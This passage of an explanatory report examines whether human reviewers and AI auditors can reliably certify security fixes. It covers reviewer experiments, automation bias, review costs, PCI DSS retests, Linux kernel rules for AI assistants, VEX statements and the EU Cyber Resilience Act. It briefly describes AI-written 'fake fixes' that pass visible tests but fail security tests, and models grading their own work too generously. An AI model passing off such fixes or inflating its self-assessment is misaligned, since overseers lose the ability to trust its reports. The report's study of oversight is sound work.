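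Qi and colleagues also tested whether software could have caught the incomplete fixes. They trained seven older, specialized models to recognize vulnerable functions. Five of them flagged fewer than 14% of the functions that an incomplete fix had left vulnerable. The other two also flagged more than half of the fully repaired functions. They left out large language models, which might have memorized these cases, so the test doesn't show how well a current AI auditor would do.

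### Telling good fixes from bad ones

Historical error rates show how many bad fixes got through, but not how many the reviewers stopped. Papotti, Paramitha and Massacci (2024) tested reviewers directly by asking master's students in computer science to judge suggested fixes for seven vulnerabilities in Java software. They analysed the answers of 72 students. The fixes came from older automatic repair tools, not language models, and all had passed the available tests, so the students had to rely on reading. Experts had already classified each fix as correct, partially correct (the vulnerability is closed but something else may break) or wrong.

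The students recognized 43% of the wrong fixes as wrong and called 11% of them correct. They recognized only 24% of the correct fixes as correct. Papotti and colleagues found this encouraging because it suggests that reviewers can quickly discard many bad fixes.

If 60% of the fixes had been correct and the rest wrong, the formula for true certificates implies that about 77% of the fixes the students called correct really were. If the rest had been partially correct, the figure would be about 84%, because the students mistook only 7% of those for correct ones. This is close to the estimate for the two model judges in *PATCHEVAL*, which also rejected most of the correct fixes. Professionals might do much better, since 58% of the students had no experience of finding vulnerabilities.

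Labels also influenced the students' choices. After the students had chosen a fix for each vulnerability, Papotti and colleagues told them which tool specialized in security, truthfully for half of them and falsely for the other half, and let them choose again. In both groups, fixes labeled as coming from the security tool became more popular, whether or not they worked. Among students given true information, 36 switches were from one wrong fix to another and 17 were from a correct fix to a wrong one. The real security tool had produced a correct fix for only one of the seven vulnerabilities. Papotti and colleagues suspect authority bias, a tendency to believe a source because of its standing.

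### Choosing between two working fixes

Reviewers may treat a fix differently if they think an AI wrote it. *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 111 master's students and 14 professionals. Each participant studied four real vulnerabilities in Java software. Two let an attacker trap a program in an endless loop, one let a malicious archive write files outside the intended folder, and one could expose private files through a crafted document. For each vulnerability, participants saw one fix by GPT-4o and one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without knowing that models had written them. They rated both fixes, chose one and explained why.

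Iannone and colleagues then told participants, falsely, that a person had written one of the fixes and an AI the other, and let them switch their choice. The researchers attributed the participant's chosen fix to the person half the time and to the AI the other half. After removing people who withheld consent or failed attention checks, they analysed 79 students and all 14 professionals.

Participants preferred fixes that they could understand, that seemed to keep the program working and remove the vulnerability, and that needed no further changes. A one-point advantage on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of choosing a fix by about 2.6 for seeming to keep the program working, 2.5 for being understandable, and 2.1 for seeming to remove the vulnerability. How clear a fix was therefore mattered about as much as whether it seemed to work. Comments in the code also considerably influenced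 82% of participants, by their own account. A model can easily add clear, confident comments to a faulty fix, but this experiment could not show whether people would then approve it.

The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their explanations and ease of understanding in 43%. The students mentioned security more than any other reason, in 49% of their explanations. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have assumed the fixes were secure because they knew the fixes had passed the tests. That assumption did no harm here, but it could if a reviewer assumed a fix was secure because an AI auditor had passed it.

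The table shows how often participants switched after learning the supposed author.

| Group | Switched when told an AI had written their choice | Switched when told a person had written it |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 19.0% (30 of 158) | 6.3% (10 of 158) |
| Professionals | 7.1% (2 of 28) | 7.1% (2 of 28) |
| Everyone | 17.2% (32 of 186) | 6.5% (12 of 186) |

Some people probably switched because they had looked at the code again, but that can't explain why the AI label led to almost three times as many switches, since everyone could take a second look. The professionals showed no such bias, but they made only four switches in total, so the experiment could easily have missed a bias among them.

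These results show which fixes participants preferred, not whether they could catch bad ones, because the researchers had checked all eight fixes by hand and judged them sound. Participants also couldn't run the tests, look through the rest of the project or reject both fixes. The students' distrust of AI might make them examine AI-written code more carefully, or it might only make them reject good fixes.

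### Repairing code with an AI's help

*Helpful or Harmful?* (Biolo, Tezza and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which each participant repairs four vulnerable Python programs, two with an AI chat assistant and two without. Participants can run a visible set of tests as often as they like. After a participant submits a repair, the researchers run hidden tests that attack the same flaw in other ways. A repair counts as a "fake fix" if it passes the visible tests of the program's functions but fails any security test. The researchers expect more fake fixes with AI help than without it.

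Their pilot study suggested the opposite. Eight PhD students made 16 repairs with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old model, and 16 without it. Eight of the assisted repairs both worked and were secure, compared with seven of the unassisted ones. Two of the unassisted repairs were fake fixes, compared with none of the assisted ones.

These numbers are too small to support a conclusion. If the assistant had no effect, there would still be about a 24% chance that both fake fixes would be among the 16 unassisted repairs (16/32 × 15/31). Twelve of the 32 attempts also ran out of time. For the main study, Biolo and colleagues plan to recruit 60 freelance developers and extend the time limit from 20 to 30 minutes per program.

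The students' explanations are more worrying than their scores. They said they did not understand the vulnerabilities or the databases very well, so they relied on the assistant and did little to check its output. Someone approving a fix in unfamiliar code could easily do the same, although the students were repairing code with an AI, not reviewing its work.

### When the reviewer already knows the verdict

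Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little scrutiny. A reviewer with this bias may approve a bad fix because the AI auditor passed it, or look only at problems the auditor flagged.

Experiments on writing secure code, which Biolo and colleagues summarize, give mixed evidence. Serafini and colleagues had 76 people use a version of ChatGPT altered to recommend MD5, an outdated and insecure way of scrambling data. Warnings did not stop participants from relying too much on the chatbot. Perry and colleagues found that people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code on four of five tasks but rated it as more secure. In a study by Sandoval and colleagues, however, an assistant made little difference. Steenhoek and colleagues watched 17 professional developers try an AI tool on production code. Only a quarter of its fixes were useful without significant problems,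 and many of the rest contained placeholders instead of working code, which a reviewer can hardly miss.

None of these studies asked people to review a fix that an AI auditor had already passed. It is still possible to work out how much damage automation bias could do. Suppose the reviewer accepts the auditor's verdict without a real examination in a share *d* of cases, and catches a share *c* of the bad fixes in the others. Of the bad fixes that the auditor passed, the reviewer then catches

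(1 − *d*)·*c*.

The imaginary auditor at the start issued 69 certificates, 12 of them false. A reviewer who examined every fix, caught half of the bad ones and rejected no sound ones would remove 6 of the 12, raising the share of true certificates from 83% to about 90%. But if 90% of human checks are as cursory as Jarrett of Veracode suggested, *d* would be 0.9, and the same reviewer would catch only 5% of the bad fixes, or fewer than one of the 12. The share of bad fixes caught on careful examination, *c*, might also be lower than usual, because the bad fixes that get past an auditor are probably the more convincing ones.

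A reviewer who has seen the auditor's verdict may agree only because of it, so it would help if reviewers recorded their own verdict first. Agreement would then be evidence that the fix works, at least where the reviewer and the model don't tend to make the same mistakes.

In the experiments by Papotti and colleagues and Iannone and colleagues, participants committed to a fix before they learned anything about its source. Some still switched afterwards because of a label, so deciding first didn't protect them completely. Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the label first, so we can't tell how much deciding first helped. The labels also described who had written a fix, not whether an auditor had passed it.

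Iannone and colleagues propose a follow-up study that would come closer to answering this question. Researchers would give some participants a plausible but wrong fix to start from, then check whether its errors survived in the participants' own versions. This would test for anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees.

### What a proper review costs

A reviewer who decides first has to examine every fix in full, so the auditor's work saves no time. For complex flaws, this may take a great deal of effort if 1Password's researchers, whom Wheeler quotes, are right that judging a fix takes as much understanding as writing one.

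Some of the Linux cases support them. To notice that a fix had left out tmpfs, a reviewer needed to know that tmpfs contained similar code, and nothing in the patch would have shown this. The little evidence on time gives no sign that reviewing is much quicker than writing, though the tasks were too different for a proper comparison. In the experiment by Iannone and colleagues, people took about 17 minutes to compare each pair of fixes and answer the questions, without running any code. In the pilot by Biolo and colleagues, people spent an average of 14 to 16 minutes diagnosing and repairing a small program, though only about half of them succeeded.

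The argument is weaker when the fix is bad. A reviewer can reject a fix after finding one fault, but has to rule out every fault to approve it. For example, anyone who looked up the one function involved would have noticed the misread return value in the Linux device check. Needing to find only one fault may partly explain why the students recognized wrong fixes more often than correct ones. Human reviewers could therefore reject bad fixes with fairly little effort, even if certifying good ones takes a lot.

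1Password's argument also leaves out that a fix written by a person needs a reviewer too. Let *W* be the cost of writing a fix, *R* the cost of reviewing one, and *s* the share of AI-written fixes that are sound when they reach the reviewer. On average, the reviewer has to examine 1/*s* of them to find a sound one. If the cost of running the model is negligible, the reviewer makes no mistakes and a person's fix is right the first time, using AI is cheaper when

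*R*/*s* < *W* + *R*, or equivalently *s* > *R*/(*W* + *R*).

If reviewing a fix takes as much work as writing one, as 1Password's researchers suggest, AI saves effort only when more than half of the fixes that reach the reviewer are sound. At the 26% that 1Password reported for its six difficult flaws, the reviewer would examine almost four fixes for each good one, so a person might as well write the fix. At the 80% that Team Atlanta found for its best configurations, after automatic checks had removed the obvious failures, AI would save more than a third of the effort. So even if review takes as much work as writing, AI can still save effort when earlier checks remove enough of the bad fixes.

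A rejected fix can still be useful. Some of the students told Papotti and colleagues that a partially correct fix gave them a good starting point for their own. Maintainers in Patch the Planet likewise repaired or extended some fixes instead of rejecting them. Their corrections are the best evidence that people who know the code catch faults that earlier reviewers missed, but they don't show how many faults the maintainers missed.

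The instructions reviewers get also matter. Papotti and colleagues cite an online experiment in which Braz and colleagues had 150 developers review code that contained a vulnerability. Developers told to look for security problems were more likely to find it than those given no special instructions. Adding a security checklist did not significantly improve detection further.

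## Who signs the certificate and answers for it

Unlike a language model, a human reviewer can be held accountable for approving a bad fix. People might therefore want a human signature on the certificate even if AI auditors became better at judging fixes. But a signature guarantees only what the signer has promised, and in several established schemes that is much less than "this fix works".

### The retest after a penetration test

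Businesses that handle payment cards follow a security standard called PCI DSS. It includes penetration tests, in which testers attack a system with its owner's permission. WithPCI's *11.4.4 Exploitable vulnerabilities and security weaknesses found during penetration testing are corrected* reproduces the rule in version 4.0.1 of the standard for handling flaws the testers find. The business must correct the flaw in line with its own assessment of the risk, and then "Penetration testing is repeated to verify the corrections."

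Schellman, a firm that assesses businesses against the standard, gives the example of a business whose policy allows six months to correct low-risk flaws. Schellman's assessors would judge the business by that policy. The firm adds that a different tester can do the retest, but whoever does it must have suitable training or experience and be organizationally independent of the systems under test. A team therefore could not normally retest its own fix.

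According to GuidePoint Security's *Penetration Testing*, the retest covers only the flaws found in the original test. This rule does not require the business to repair new ones, though a later quarterly scan may catch them. In effect, the standard requires the tester to rerun the attack. A hurried tester could take "verify the corrections" to mean only that, while a careful one could also try other routes to the same flaw. In *PatchBench*, many AI-written fixes would have passed the hurried retest but failed the careful one.

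An assessor later examines the penetration test results to check that the business has met the requirement. The assessor may therefore decide based on a record that the attack failed, without ever looking at the repaired code.

### What the PCI council lets AI do

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in PCI Assessments* (2025) allows assessors to use AI to review documents, source code, system settings and logs, draft working papers, and suggest wording for the final report. AI should not make "final decisions or judgments" about compliance, either for individual requirements or for the whole report. So an AI tool could point out that a flaw is missing from the retest results, but a person has to decide whether the business has met the retest rule.

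The council's reason is that AI is a tool, and "as a tool it cannot be held responsible." The lead assessor and the assessment company answer for the outcome, including any errors the AI made. To help them catch those errors, the council asks companies to test their AI tools against known benchmarks, compare AI-written material with the raw evidence, and have a qualified person who did not build the tool validate its accuracy. These checks would do more than the signature to make a verdict correct. But each company sets its own accuracy criteria, so two assessors could accept very different error rates.

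A business may also use its own AI to monitor whether it complies. In that case, assessors "cannot rely on the AI's assessment of evidence" and must take their own samples, examine systems and interview people, so a certificate from the business's AI would not be enough. The guidance is for assessors and does not cover whether a penetration tester may use an AI agent to do the retest.

### The Linux sign-off

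Patches for the Linux kernel carry a "Signed-off-by" line with a person's name. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags."

The line certifies a developer's right to submit a patch, so this is not a ban on AI certifying that patches work. By adding the line, developers declare that they "wrote it or otherwise have the right to pass it on", in the words of the kernel text copied in Android's *Sign your work*, and they could honestly declare this about a patch that doesn't work. The full declaration is the Developer Certificate of Origin. The Linux Foundation's *Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO)* explains that each developer makes it when contributing code, and that virtually all the projects the foundation hosts and supports use it.

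The kernel's rules cover patch quality separately, requiring the submitter to review all the AI-generated code and take "full responsibility for the contribution". They set no penalty for failing to do so, and the sign-off line doesn't show how carefully the submitter read the code.

It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026) traces the Linux kernel's policy on AI-assisted code to a 2025 meeting of maintainers. They agreed that a person must be accountable for every patch, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome, and that contributors should disclose their tools. Sasha Levin, who had pushed for a documented consensus, promised to write it down but did not commit to enforcing it. The policy shipped with Linux 7.0 and asked contributors to mark AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag.

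The Linux kernel documentation now also requires AI assistants to build a fix and confirm that it works, either with a program that reproduces the bug or "by re-running a complete analysis". The second option is much weaker, because the same model may repeat the mistake it made in its first analysis.

The same instructions recommend writing the fix in the session that found the bug, because the model still has its earlier reasoning. That may produce better fixes, but Khullar and colleagues found that models judge their own work too generously when they have just produced it. The kernel's instructions do not call for a new session before the check.

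If the assistant could not build or test the fix, or could not reproduce the bug, it must say so explicitly, because maintainers "waste too much time" on unverified reports and untested fixes. This disclosure would also make any certificate more informative. The assistant must leave the result for a person to review and never send anything itself.

### What a machine-readable "fixed" asserts

A company that uses a piece of software may never see the ticket or the patch. It may instead receive a VEX statement, which gives the status of a product with respect to one vulnerability in a form that other software can read. (VEX stands for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange.) CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, published a specification that experts from across the industry had drafted, CISA's *Minimum Requirements for Vulnerability Exploitability eXchange (VEX)* (2023). It is not official CISA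 policy, and nobody has to follow it. It allows four statuses:

| Status | What the author asserts | What the author must add |
|---|---|---|
| Not affected | The vulnerability does not affect the product | A reason |
| Affected | The vulnerability affects the product | What users should do about it |
| Fixed | The product contains a fix | Nothing further |
| Under investigation | Nobody has reached a conclusion yet | Nothing further |

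An author who declares a product unaffected must choose from a list of standard justifications, such as the vulnerable code being absent, or explain the verdict in words, but an author who declares it fixed doesn't have to explain anything. The author can use optional notes, which "MAY convey information about how [status] was determined", to record a rerun, a human review or an AI verdict, or can leave them empty.

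A statement about the Firefox stylesheet flaw, for example, could list the catalogue number CVE-2026-4691, the repaired versions of Firefox and the status "fixed". It would meet the minimum requirements without mentioning that a tester had tried one page, or that Mozilla had moved the root cause to a separate ticket.

CISA is stricter about who makes the statement. The author "MUST be an individual or organization" and is responsible for the content. A separate, optional field lists any tools that helped generate the document. An AI auditor could therefore produce the verdict and write the whole document, but a person or organization must be named as the author. That author can be the software's supplier or a third party.

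The author should also sign the document digitally, or use a similar mechanism, so that recipients can confirm who issued it and that nobody has altered it since. A signature adds no evidence about the fix, and a valid one may make a false "fixed" more persuasive.

### What European law asks of manufacturers

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) places responsibility on the manufacturers of commercial software and connected devices sold in the EU market. They must "address and remediate vulnerabilities without delay", in proportion to the risks, and carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of their products' security. They must do this throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if shorter. Once an update is available, they must normally publish information about the vulnerability it fixes.

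These duties apply from 11 December 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt unless the manufacturer substantially modifies them afterwards.

Separate reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. It must also send a final report, including details of the update, within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. These duties cover older products too. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, European Commission guidance from July 2026 confirms that the reporting duty continues even after a manufacturer stops supporting a product.

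The vulnerability-handling rules don't define a test that a fix must pass or specify who or what should check it, so a manufacturer could use an AI auditor. But the act requires manufacturers to keep reports of the tests that show their products and vulnerability handling comply. A manufacturer that knows or has reason to believe that a product doesn't comply must correct it immediately, or withdraw or recall it if appropriate. So a certificate would not protect a manufacturer that ignored a credible report of a bypass.

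Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities must consider all relevant circumstances, including how serious the breach was and how long it lasted. The act does not settle whether relying in good faith on an AI auditor's verdict would reduce a manufacturer's fine, or whether failing to check that verdict would increase it.

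Under the act, a named person signs the declaration of conformity, which the manufacturer issues on its "sole responsibility". But this declaration covers the product as a whole. The vulnerability-handling rules don't require a signature for each later fix, so the manufacturer could ship thousands of fixes without anyone personally vouching for them, though it would still be liable.

The act also separates the person who signs off an open-source patch from the company that may have to pay if the patch fails. It does not apply to people who contribute code to open-source products they are not responsible for, and the foundations and similar bodies that support such projects are exempt from fines. A manufacturer that builds an open-source component into its product must exercise due diligence and handle vulnerabilities in that component. If an incomplete kernel fix left a company's router open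 to attack, the authorities could pursue the company, but generally not the volunteer who signed off the patch.

### Three ways to divide the work

The most common arrangement in these texts is for AI to gather evidence and a person to decide. The PCI Security Standards Council and the kernel's developers have adopted versions of it, and the big AI companies recommend it to customers. A PCI assessor should have the raw evidence as well as the AI's summary, and answers for a false verdict along with the assessment company. A kernel contributor has the code, the test result and a list of what the assistant could not do. The contributor also answers for a false verdict, but does not work under a formal programme as the assessor does.

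Even if the rules stay the same, the human check in this arrangement can become as cursory as Jarrett of Veracode expected. The signer would then see only the AI's conclusion but still be responsible for it. That may be unfair to the signer, and it would give users little extra protection.

AI can also decide routine cases and leave the rest to people. OpenAI came close to this in its internal security drive, where people reviewed the consequential changes. The arrangement depends on sorting cases correctly, because reviewers might not see a small patch that looks routine but leaves the root cause in place. OpenAI was repairing its own systems, so it would bear much of the harm from a false verdict. A software vendor that worked this way would pass more of the risk to its customers, although the Cyber Resilience Act would hold the vendor responsible in Europe. The PCI council's guidance would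 not allow this division in an assessment, since a person must judge every requirement.

Google's ClusterFuzz is an older example of software that closes cases by itself, using a fixed rule instead of a language model. When it wrongly marked a memory flaw as fixed, no person had made that judgment.

In the third arrangement, people audit only samples of the AI's verdicts. 1Password's study worked roughly this way. Researchers checked some of the models' grades by hand, but nobody relied on an individual grade to close a vulnerability. The researchers answered for the published percentages, and critics held them to account.

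For products that undergo an outside examination, the European Union requires an approved assessment body to periodically audit how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. The audit covers the manufacturer's process rather than a sample of AI verdicts, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the product. Under the PCI council's rule, assessors sample the underlying evidence and are not allowed to rely on the client's AI verdicts.

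Sampling is a good way to learn how often an auditor is wrong, but it corrects few of the errors. The imaginary auditor at the start issued 69 certificates, 12 of which were false. A person who checked 10 of the 69 at random without making mistakes would have about an 87% chance of finding at least one false certificate. But on average they would find fewer than two, and the other ten or so would remain in force. That person could reasonably sign a statement about the auditor's error rate, but not one about any particular fix outside the sample.
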